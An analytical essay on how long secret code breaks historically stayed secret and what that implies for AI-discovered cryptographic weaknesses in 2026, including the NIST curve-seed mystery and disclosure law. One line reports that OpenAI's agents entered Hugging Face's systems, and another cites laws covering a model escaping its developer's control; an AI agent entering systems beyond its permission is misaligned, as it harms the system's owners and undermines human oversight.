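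Secrets also lasted longer when the holder had few capable rivals. The three mathematical leads with the best-known dates ended when academics took up the subject, and the longest, about sixteen years, began when there was little public research on ciphers. In the Second World War, Germany was the weaker rival. Kahn observes in *Why Germany Lost the Code War* (1980) that the Germans did not solve high-level Allied systems comparable to Enigma, except for Royal Navy codes until about 1943. Germany therefore had little chance to learn from Allied messages that its own ciphers had been broken. The Allies did learn from German messages that Germany was reading their convoy cipher and attaché code, and Germany lost access to the first after about fifteen months and the second after about six. A holder therefore needs secure communications of its own to keep a break for long.

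Germany's confidence in its ciphers made the Allies' task easier. Ratcliff's comparative study of codebreaking in the Second World War contrasts this confidence with the Allies' search for their own leaks. The contrast holds up fairly well, although Britain was slow to replace the convoy cipher. Crypto AG's customers fit this pattern less well. Several stayed after finding that their machines were weak, so a target may keep a bad system without trusting it.

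In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) treats a broken code, like a double agent or a new weapon, as a resource that each use puts at risk. The holder must choose between using it now and saving it for something more important. Axelrod compares this choice to a game played with one die. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and a player who stops collects $3 for every spot showing. On average, a player who always takes the first roll makes $7, one who waits for a three or better makes $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3. The holder should therefore ignore small opportunities but not wait for a perfect one.

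The historical cases support him only in part. In about five of the twenty, the holder lost its secret by using it. Britain deliberately gave up its access to Soviet telegrams and put its German source at risk in 1917, German commanders gave away two sources by repeating what they had read, and Flame had to deliver its forged certificate to the target. The other holders mostly lost their advantage for reasons unrelated to how they had used it, and cover stories let the Allies act on Enigma repeatedly.

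A distinction in Axelrod's *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack* helps explain this. "Stealth" is a resource's ability to survive being used, and "persistence" is its ability to survive while its holder leaves it unused. Reading intercepted messages is stealthy but not always persistent, since a new codebook can end it overnight. A software exploit is less stealthy, even if the flaw behind it would last for years unused.

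Secrets may also not last as long as they used to. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argued in 2015 that intelligence agencies could no longer count on keeping important secrets for 25 years or more, which is when American documents are normally due for release. During the Cold War, agencies listened from outside Soviet territory and worked with a few large telephone companies. Spies who betrayed them told Moscow, not the newspapers, as happened with Venona. Now agencies break into equipment that ordinary people also use. The owners may notice, and the break-ins give insiders a reason to go to the press. Agencies also depend on contractors who are less loyal to them, and a leaker can publish without a newspaper.

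The recent cases fit this argument, since Dual_EC_DRBG lasted about seven years and EternalBlue more than five. But a break made in 2006 cannot yet have lasted 25 years, and we can't count breaks that are still secret. Purple and the German codes of the First World War also became public within nine years, long before anyone could leak a file online. The secrets that lasted longest were mostly kept during the Cold War, so they may have been the exception.

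## What the record implies for a company or state that holds an AI discovery in secret

How long a new secret lasts depends largely on how soon somebody else finds the same thing. Suppose others have a chance *r* of rediscovering the secret in any year, and that this chance never changes. The holder has to escape rediscovery every year, so the probability of still being the only holder after *t* years is

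(1 − *r*)ᵗ

RAND's researchers found that outsiders rediscovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of secret software flaws in a year. At that rate, a company or state that keeps a discovery secret has about a 75 per cent chance of going five years without an outsider finding and disclosing it. At 20 per cent a year, the chance is about 33 per cent. Nobody has measured the rate for discoveries made with AI, so the 20 per cent rate is only an illustration.

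| Yearly rediscovery rate | Still alone after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

The formula covers only rediscovery, which ended the holder's lead in four of the twenty historical cases. Theft, leaks or new equipment could end an advantage much sooner.

Someone else may also make the same discovery without the holder knowing. Around the start of the Second World War, British and German scientists each found that strips of aluminium dropped from aircraft would confuse radar. Armed Forces Journal's *Secret weapons & cyberwar* (2012) describes how both countries held back from using the strips because each feared that the enemy would copy them. Neither knew that the other already had them. RAND's method would have missed a rediscovery like this.

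### Several rivals

RAND's rate covers all outsiders together, but an AI company may be more concerned about a few particular rivals. If *n* rivals search independently, and each has a yearly chance *r* of success, the holder's chance of still being alone after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿᵗ. If each rival's yearly chance is 5.7 per cent, the holder's chance of still being alone after five years is 75 per cent with one rival, 31 per cent with four and 5 per cent with ten.

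Rivals with similar models tend to succeed or fail together. The formula treats rivals as independent, so it overstates how much a fourth one adds to the chance of rediscovery. But a rival whose model resembles the holder's is also more likely to find what the holder found. This second effect is probably larger, because the holder's success shows that such a model can solve the problem.

The rate will also probably change. If it began at 5.7 per cent and doubled every year as models improved, the holder would have a 65 per cent chance of still being the only one with the discovery after three years, but only a 3 per cent chance after five. But a secret that survives its first few years may be hard to find, and could last much longer than average.

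### Why AI discoveries cluster

In July 2026 Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, sent a friend a new proof in quantum cryptography. The friend was in a meeting with his adviser, Prabhanjan Ananth, hearing about another proof of the same result, which Ananth had written with Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles. The two papers went to a public archive three hours apart, according to Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*.

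The proofs concerned a kind of encryption that stops anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. That July, he and Sahai heard the question raised again in a Berkeley talk, and both gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. Ragavan checked the model's work every two hours and redirected it when necessary. Ananth and Sahai used software that had the model propose solutions and criticise them. Both approaches produced the same result on the same day.

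Both groups had learned of the question from the talk, and the release had given them the means to answer it at the same time. Rival AI companies are in a similar position. They train their models on many of the same papers, and the most valuable targets in cryptography are published standards, so everyone knows what to attack. Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it."

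### The one-month gap

The weaknesses announced in December 2026 may be another example. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that Anthropic found a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it supports Valsorda's inference about which method was affected. The two findings were about a month apart, although the reported dates allow anything from a day to almost two months.

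At RAND's rate of 5.7 per cent a year, the chance of a rediscovery within a month is only about 0.5 per cent, so that rate looks far too low for this case. The chance is about 17 per cent at a rate of 90 per cent a year and about 44 per cent at 99.9 per cent, and a single observation can't show which of these rates is closer to the truth.

The case also became known partly because the gap was short. If either company had found a weakness that nobody else will find until 2030, there would be no gap to report yet. Another doubt is that "reproduced" could mean OpenAI had heard something about Anthropic's result. The companies say they found the weaknesses separately, but even a rumour that a problem can be solved would help the next team.

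### One model, many discoveries

A code break gives its holder access to one system until the target changes that system. But a company whose model found one weakness can use the model to look for another.

Suppose a model finds ten weaknesses, each with a 75 per cent chance of remaining exclusive for five years. If the chances are independent, there is only a 6 per cent chance that all ten remain exclusive, but at least one almost certainly will. Even if each weakness has a 20 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance of keeping at least one for five years is 98 per cent. However, a rival that builds an equally strong model might find most of the ten within a few months, so the holder's advantage depends more on how long its model stays ahead than on any one discovery.

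Outsiders cannot easily measure that lead, because a company's strongest model may be one it has not released. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing such models when they found the weaknesses announced in December. A company could even build a hidden advantage without planning to. If it delays a release for safety reasons, its researchers can still use the model, and outsiders will underestimate what the company can do.

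The American government knows more about unreleased AI models than the public does. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines these models more thoroughly than people realised, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It also reports that AI companies had been telling the government since the summer about their unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. By this account, the companies thought they could plausibly "crack" encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so.

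A large secret advantage is not always decisive. Armed Forces Journal rated about two dozen secret weapons and found that most had helped only in narrow circumstances, with the atomic bomb as the exception. The ratings are subjective, and the article accepts a version of the Coventry story that the evidence does not support. Secrecy itself sometimes did harm. France developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, in secret before its 1870 war with Prussia, then gave it to artillerymen who did not understand it and used it from too far away. An AI model that can work on almost anything is hard to compare with a weapon that has one use.

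### Theft and loose talk

The Soviet agent at Bletchley Park could copy decrypts, but he could not take the thousands of people and the machines that produced them. An AI model is a set of files, so a thief who copied them and had enough computers could run the model and look for everything its owner might find, including weaknesses the owner had not yet discovered.

VandeHei reports that some American intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work on encryption, and that the companies are responsible for their own security. The NSA is now working with them against foreign spying, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

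Company employees are also under much weaker discipline than Bletchley Park's wartime staff. By the end of November, The Information's *Why Anthropic's Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* was describing clues that included vague social media posts by employees and accounts from researchers who said they had seen the findings. The rumours mixed truth with error. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger Zvi (2026) thinks that much of the early talk began when some readers mistook a prediction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for a leak. Aaronson had said that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells".

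The companies kept the most important details to themselves. According to VandeHei, they kept the secret for months, and nobody has published the method. But it is much easier to keep a method secret for two months than for thirty years, particularly when employees can leave for a competitor.

### When the holder uses the broken system too

Britain did not use the German Enigma for its own messages, so Bletchley Park could keep quiet about the machine's weaknesses without endangering British banks and ministries. A weakness in widely used cryptography, however, threatens the holder's own citizens, companies and government. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace the affected cryptography in their own systems by the middle of 2027. A holder that protects only its own systems leaves everyone else exposed, and outsiders may notice that it has replaced its cryptography.

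The holder's country is also harmed when part of a secret gets out. Geo News reported that the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the warning of 2 December. The government would not say which methods were weak, so people looked for hints. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the conflicting advice they found. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the warning. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that P-256 was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

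Soghoian, an independent security expert, understands that the cryptographers who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush to replace their encryption without the years of planning and testing that prepared computers for the date change in 2000. Hurried changes can bring down important systems. Saying too little creates this risk, although announcing the affected method might also have caused a rush.

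### Withholding a weakness to exploit it

A holder can keep a weakness secret and use it. Few people in the dispute of December 2026 defend this openly, but governments did it with Enigma, Crypto AG and EternalBlue. The best argument for it is that intelligence can save lives, as naval Enigma decrypts did in the Atlantic. A state that reveals a weakness gives up such intelligence, while its adversaries may keep whatever weaknesses they have found. This argument is stronger if others rarely rediscover such weaknesses and the holder's own people do not use the broken system.

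Neither condition seems to hold for a weakness that AI finds in common cryptography. Rivals can search the same published standards with similar models, and the holder's own society depends on those standards. The holder might protect its government's secrets first and keep reading other people's messages, but an adversary that rediscovered the weakness could read the messages of the holder's banks, companies and citizens, who would not know they needed to protect themselves.

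Wang's suspicion that the NSA had known of the weakness for years is unproven. If the agency did know and kept quiet to exploit it, Soghoian says, organisations lost years in which they could have replaced their encryption in an orderly way. Soghoian argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should help decide whether to disclose such weaknesses. The American process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

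### Withholding a weakness while others repair it

A holder can also keep the details secret while others replace the broken system, as Anthropic and OpenAI are doing. In their joint statement, the two companies do not explain why they are withholding their methods, though presumably they want to keep attackers from using them. They say they look for weaknesses because they need to know what a model can do before they release it, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and because systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them. They also note that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too. So they want to continue testing their models, but they have restricted access to the findings and are making it harder for customers to repeat them.

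The case for keeping a weakness secret is strongest when it can be repaired quickly. In cryptography, the repair is to replace the affected method everywhere, which is slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI originally expected to take several years to finish replacing it in their own systems, though they have since brought the date forward. If outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of finding the weakness in any year, the chance that they miss it is about 89 per cent over six months but only 41 per cent over four years. If their yearly chance is 50 per cent, those figures fall to 71 and 6 per cent. Secrecy could therefore protect the systems that organisations replace first, but probably not the slowest ones.

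Defenders also need to know what to replace. Soghoian criticises NIST for telling organisations to hurry without naming an algorithm. The companies could reply that naming it would show attackers where to look, as the correction to SHA did. But outsiders had already guessed from the NSA's own lists that it was elliptic curves by the time the companies published their statement, so withholding the name probably did little to hinder attackers and left many ordinary users confused.

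### The case for government control

Some people think the government, not the companies, should decide what happens to such a discovery. A company that finds a serious weakness effectively decides how long other people's secrets stay safe, although nobody elected it to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that research on codebreaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" (quoted in Geo News). VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle a sudden crisis in encryption.

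A government that receives reports from every company can also see when two of them have found the same thing. The companies themselves may not know, just as Britain and Germany did not know that they shared a radar trick. A second discovery is a strong sign that a third may follow, so the government would have better grounds for issuing a warning. VandeHei says the NSA published its warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

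But the NSA is also the agency with the most to gain from keeping a weakness secret. If it gets the first look at every finding, outsiders will have to trust it not to use the delay before disclosure for spying. The NSA could reduce this problem by letting an independent body, such as a court or a legislative committee, set a disclosure deadline, but the reported proposals do not mention this.

The proposed controls could also slow American research without stopping anyone else's. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The comparison is a little misleading, because the 90 days refer to the models' general ability and the pause affected only cryptography. Another source said some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work once it was classified. American AI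 companies employ experts from around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for them or keep them out of important research.

### Publishing promptly

Supporters of openness argue that secrecy does little for defenders and gives adversaries time. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that American consumers, businesses and the government will be more exposed to attack if researchers cannot look for weaknesses. Castro, who writes for a technology policy institute, wants to preserve both open research and responsible disclosure. Hinchcliffe, a technology analyst, rejects a "permanent monopoly over discovery" and calls for faster defence and accountable institutions.

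The MIT mathematician Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, makes the most careful version of this argument. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers may need to delay publishing a discovery that threatens systems in use, to give others time to assess it and respond. But she argues against slowing legitimate research, because that would leave defenders ignorant of weaknesses that adversaries might find anyway. Cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

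(Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but the argument does not depend on it.)

Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser in their joint statement. The article supports their wish to keep testing their models and allows a delay in publishing the methods, but it does not support the reported pause in their cryptography research.

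The record suggests that Goldwasser is right about containment when many capable people work on the same problem, as they did with HAWK. The record is less clear on problems that few people study, since GCHQ and IBM kept discoveries to themselves for years. A pause at the leading companies might also delay rivals who learn from their publications. But it would not stop a rival that already had a strong enough model, and the companies that paused would learn of the weakness later.

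Publishing a full attack immediately is harder to defend if people still depend on the broken system. Publishing the attack on HAWK did little harm because HAWK was only a candidate for a standard and its designers could withdraw it within a day. Withdrawing elliptic curves would take much longer, and publishing an attack on them would give it to people who could not have found it themselves. No later repair would protect messages that an adversary had already collected.

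A holder could instead name the affected method early and publish the attack on a fixed date, after the most important systems have changed. This would let researchers check the finding and limit how long anyone could exploit it in private. Anthropic and OpenAI have set a date for replacing their own cryptography but none for publishing their methods. Without a publication date, a holder that delays to allow repairs can end up keeping its methods secret even after the repairs are done.

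## What outsiders can observe

Past holders of secret code breaks gave themselves away, or nearly did, through defensive changes, success too regular for chance, technical traces, insiders who talked, and silence where people expected publication. An AI company or a state with a hidden advantage could leave the same signs, but each sign also has innocent causes. A few laws now require AI companies to report on models they use internally, but these laws deal mainly with harm, so they would have revealed little about the weaknesses found in 2026.

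### Signs that gave holders away

An organization that secretly knows a method is weak may stop relying on it, and outsiders can see the change. After the NSA corrected SHA in 1994, cryptographers knew the original had a flaw, and four years later two of them published an attack on it. The agency's 2015 advice on elliptic curves was much harder to interpret. Koblitz and Menezes called one passage "puzzling and unexpected", and people still disagree about what the agency knew.

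Outsiders might see an AI company replace its own cryptography early or stop a line of research. OpenAI paused its cryptography research, and the press reported this two days before the NSA's warning of December 2026. But a company can also pause research for legal or commercial reasons. And governments had been urging everyone to adopt post-quantum cryptography for years, so a company that switches early may only be following that advice.

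Repeated success can also make outsiders suspect a hidden capability. In August 1943 the German navy noticed that Allied forces were turning up at every one of its U-boats' meeting points, but it blamed radar and treason. A modern equivalent might be a company that keeps solving problems that known methods cannot. Outsiders would recognise this only if they knew what known methods can do, which in AI changes every few months.

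*AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes a success that looked more alarming than it was. In September 2026, AI coding agents helped set two records, sixteen days apart, for factoring the kind of number that RSA depends on. The larger number had 896 bits. But the agents had only rewritten an existing algorithm to run on many graphics processors, and the 2,048-bit keys in real use were not in danger.

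Technical traces are the hardest signs to explain away, because other people can examine them. Flame's forged certificate showed that somebody had an unpublished attack on MD5. An AI system that forges signatures or breaks into computers may leave similar evidence, and Hugging Face confirmed that OpenAI's agents had entered its systems in July 2026.

Insiders have often supplied evidence that outside experts could not. Mathematicians had shown that the NSA might have a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, but it took Edward Snowden's documents to persuade most people that it did. But an insider's knowledge becomes less reliable as it passes from person to person. On 28 November 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of results too dangerous to publish. The companies were holding something back, but much of the talk was about P versus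 NP, and what they later confirmed was far narrower.

### The missing cryptography papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model, by Aaronson's count in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They include a faster way to multiply very large numbers and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim that even approximate answers to certain problems are hard to find. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*, some leading cryptographers worried about what further advances might do to their field.

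On 22 October, Birch wrote that cryptography was "conspicuous by its absence" from the release, in which he counted 376 papers. He also passed on a report that AI companies had quietly begun testing whether their latest internal models could break important cryptographic protocols. He argued that a company whose AI could do so would have no reason to tell anyone, and compared its position to Britain's with the Zimmermann telegram.

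Birch was nearly right about the industry, since Anthropic reportedly found its elliptic-curve weakness that month. But OpenAI reportedly reproduced the result only in November, so it probably had no papers on that weakness to leave out of its October release. OpenAI may have had other cryptographic results, or a rule against publishing any, even harmless ones. It may have had none worth releasing. Outsiders would have seen the same gap in every case. They had faced a similar puzzle in the 1970s, when IBM would not explain the tables in DES and many guessed wrong about what it was hiding.

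Silence is more informative when it comes from an organization that normally publishes its attacks. Anthropic had described its attacks on HAWK and AES in detail in July 2026, so a long gap afterwards would have given outsiders some reason to wonder why. They would still have needed to know whether the company had stopped looking for attacks, was no longer finding them, or was keeping them secret.

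### The seeds of the NIST curves

A much longer false alarm began in 2000, when NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The best-known ones have the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*)

where *p* is a large prime number. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that nearly any value of *b* should be safe, as far as anyone knows, but that somebody could in principle choose one that weakens the encryption. NIST therefore published a starting number, or seed, for each curve. Anyone could put the seed through SHA-1 and check that it led to the published *b*.

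This left the question open, because nobody knew where the seeds had come from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the NSA had supplied them without explanation, so the agency could have kept trying seeds until it got a weak curve.

Suspicion grew after Snowden's documents exposed the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG. In September 2014 Daniel Bernstein, who designed the competing Curve25519, emailed Jerry Solinas of the NSA to ask about the seeds. Solinas replied that he had made them by hashing a humorous English message, but that he could no longer remember the message or the exact procedure.

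Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* quotes a second-hand version of the message, "Jerry deserves a raise." Solinas no longer had the computer he had used. When the controversy began, he tried every similar phrase he could think of, but none produced the seeds. Bob Reiter, who had written the code, did not remember the details either.

An agency with something to hide might have given this answer, but one would also expect it if two engineers had done a routine job in 1997 without imagining that anyone would ask about it years later.

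Most specialists were not worried. Koblitz and Menezes had argued that so many curves would have to be weak that somebody outside the NSA would have noticed. Valsorda found the example of Dual_EC_DRBG reassuring because its design had looked suspicious at once and software makers had needed payment to adopt it, which suggested to him that the NSA was "kinda bad at backdoors". Other people still had doubts, and Cook says these held back adoption of the curves.

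Solinas died in early 2023. That October, Valsorda offered $12,288, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity, to anyone who could find what had produced the seeds of the five main curves. He appealed especially to password crackers, who were used to guessing millions of phrases. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) includes a remark that a true conspiracy theorist would be certain nobody could find such a phrase. Nobody found one for three years, and someone who already believed in a conspiracy could have counted that as further evidence.

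No such phrase existed. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the story about the message. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. Cook adds that the search took some cleverness and a lot of brute force.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed the answer by writing his own version of the program. The original program had used the time on the computer's clock to start drand48, an ordinary random-number generator, and then tried the generator's output, 20 bytes at a time, as possible seeds. For P-256 it started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd it tried. Solinas had acted in good faith but misremembered his method, so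 everyone had been looking for the wrong thing.

This origin left the NSA very little room to rig the curves. Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange had described a way to exploit a small class of weak curves, but it required a choice of about 2⁷⁰ seeds. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have started the program at any of those seconds and picked any of the first 16 valid curves each time, it would have had only about a billion (2³⁰) seeds to choose from, roughly a trillionth of the number required.

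The program produced about twice as many valid seeds as the standards contain, and Valsorda found no good explanation for the missing ones. He allows for this in his calculation by assuming the NSA could choose among 16 curves at each starting time.

The suspicion did some damage while it lasted. Robinson (2026), writing in *A Good Day for Cryptography* for the non-profit that received the prize money, points out that such doubts erode people's trust in the cryptography they depend on. Valsorda was so satisfied with the answer that he said he would now recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519.

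Less than seven weeks later, he inferred from the NSA's December advisory that 256-bit curves of both kinds were probably broken or much weaker than anyone had thought. Both conclusions can be true because a natural weakness could affect every curve of that size, whatever its seed. If Valsorda is right, the people who distrusted P-256 had good reason to avoid it, though it was different from the one they gave.

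Anthropic told readers in October that there was "no action to be taken", which was true of the seeds. It reportedly found the elliptic-curve weakness that same month but has not said whether this was before or after the announcement.

### How much a weak sign is worth

A missing explanation or an unexpected silence should change our minds only if it is much more likely when somebody is hiding something than when nobody is. Even then, the suspicion may remain improbable if what we suspect is rare. We can calculate how much to revise the probability using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

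Suppose an AI company releases a large collection of mathematical results with no cryptography in it. The following numbers are invented. In 1 per cent of such releases, the company is hiding a serious cryptographic weakness. Companies that are hiding one leave cryptography out 90 per cent of the time, and the others leave it out 30 per cent of the time for ordinary reasons. The probability that a silent company is hiding a weakness is then

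(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03

In 1,000 releases, 10 companies would be hiding a weakness, and 9 of those would leave cryptography out. So would 297 of the other 990. Silence would therefore roughly triple the probability of a hidden weakness, from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, but 297 of the 306 silent companies would still be hiding nothing.

A second sign can help a lot. Suppose half the companies hiding a weakness also pause their cryptography research, and only 5 per cent of the others do. A silent company that also pauses its research then has about a 23 per cent chance of hiding a weakness. This assumes the two signs are independent. If a single rumour made people notice the silence and believe there was a pause, the second sign adds much less.

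The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. After Anthropic published its attacks in July 2026, a reasonable person might have put the probability of a hidden weakness well above 1 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, the same silence would have raised it to about 43 per cent. The NIST seeds were weaker evidence than either the attacks or the silence. An honest engineer could easily have forgotten how he made them, so the lack of an explanation should hardly have changed anyone's estimate.

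### What companies must report

Governments can reduce the guesswork by requiring companies to report what their models can do. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for the most advanced models. These rules mostly concern the harm a model might cause, so they may not cover a mathematical discovery, which does no harm until someone uses it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from their internal use of models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these internal risks, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

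The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. Researchers who direct a model to look for weaknesses in cryptography do not clearly create such a risk.

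The findings of 2026 were probably not reportable safety incidents under California's SB 53 either, since no one has described any harm or loss of control. A few state officials might have learned in general terms, from a quarterly summary, that an unreleased model was unusually good at cryptanalysis. The public would not have learned this, because the law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. The law also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the company releases it.

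New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would have revealed nothing in 2026. The governor signed it in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law closely. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. A discovery like those of 2026 would probably not count as an incident under this law either, and if it did, the office would learn of it before the public.

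Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories assess their most capable models for several dangers, including help with large-scale cyberattacks. They report the results to the EU's AI Office when they put a model on the European market, but the public sees at most a summary.

The AI Act also requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a certain threshold of training computation. The Commission may therefore know that a model exists before its release, but the notice does not cover what the model has discovered. Since the weaknesses came from unreleased models, the AI Office would probably have heard about them, if at all, only when the companies prepared to sell those models in Europe.

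### Whistleblowers and government testers

SB 53 protects employees whose work involves the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. New York's act has no such protections, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

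An employee worried about the cryptographic findings could have used the Californian protection only if both the job and the danger met these definitions. The employee's report would have gone to officials, and the federal government already knew about the findings. The protection would matter more if a company had told nobody.

Europe's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has a confidential channel for reports. The law sometimes also protects employees who go public, for instance when they reasonably believe that a danger is imminent. But a company does not break the AI Act merely by keeping a mathematical discovery secret, and everyone who has spoken officially about these weaknesses has denied that they are an immediate threat.

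Government testers have a better chance of learning about such a discovery. Since 2024, American and British institutes have tested some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies, and the NSA reportedly examines unreleased models too.

Such tests could have shown officials that the models were good at cryptanalysis, but might well have missed these weaknesses. The attacks on HAWK and AES each took days to find, and the one on AES took weeks to check. Testers who also have to look for biological, cyber and other dangers would struggle to spend that long on one encryption method. Any discovery they made would have reached their own government first, and perhaps its allies.

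The government learned of the weaknesses because the companies told it. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite no law that required them to tell the government. The public heard nothing official until the NSA issued its warning.
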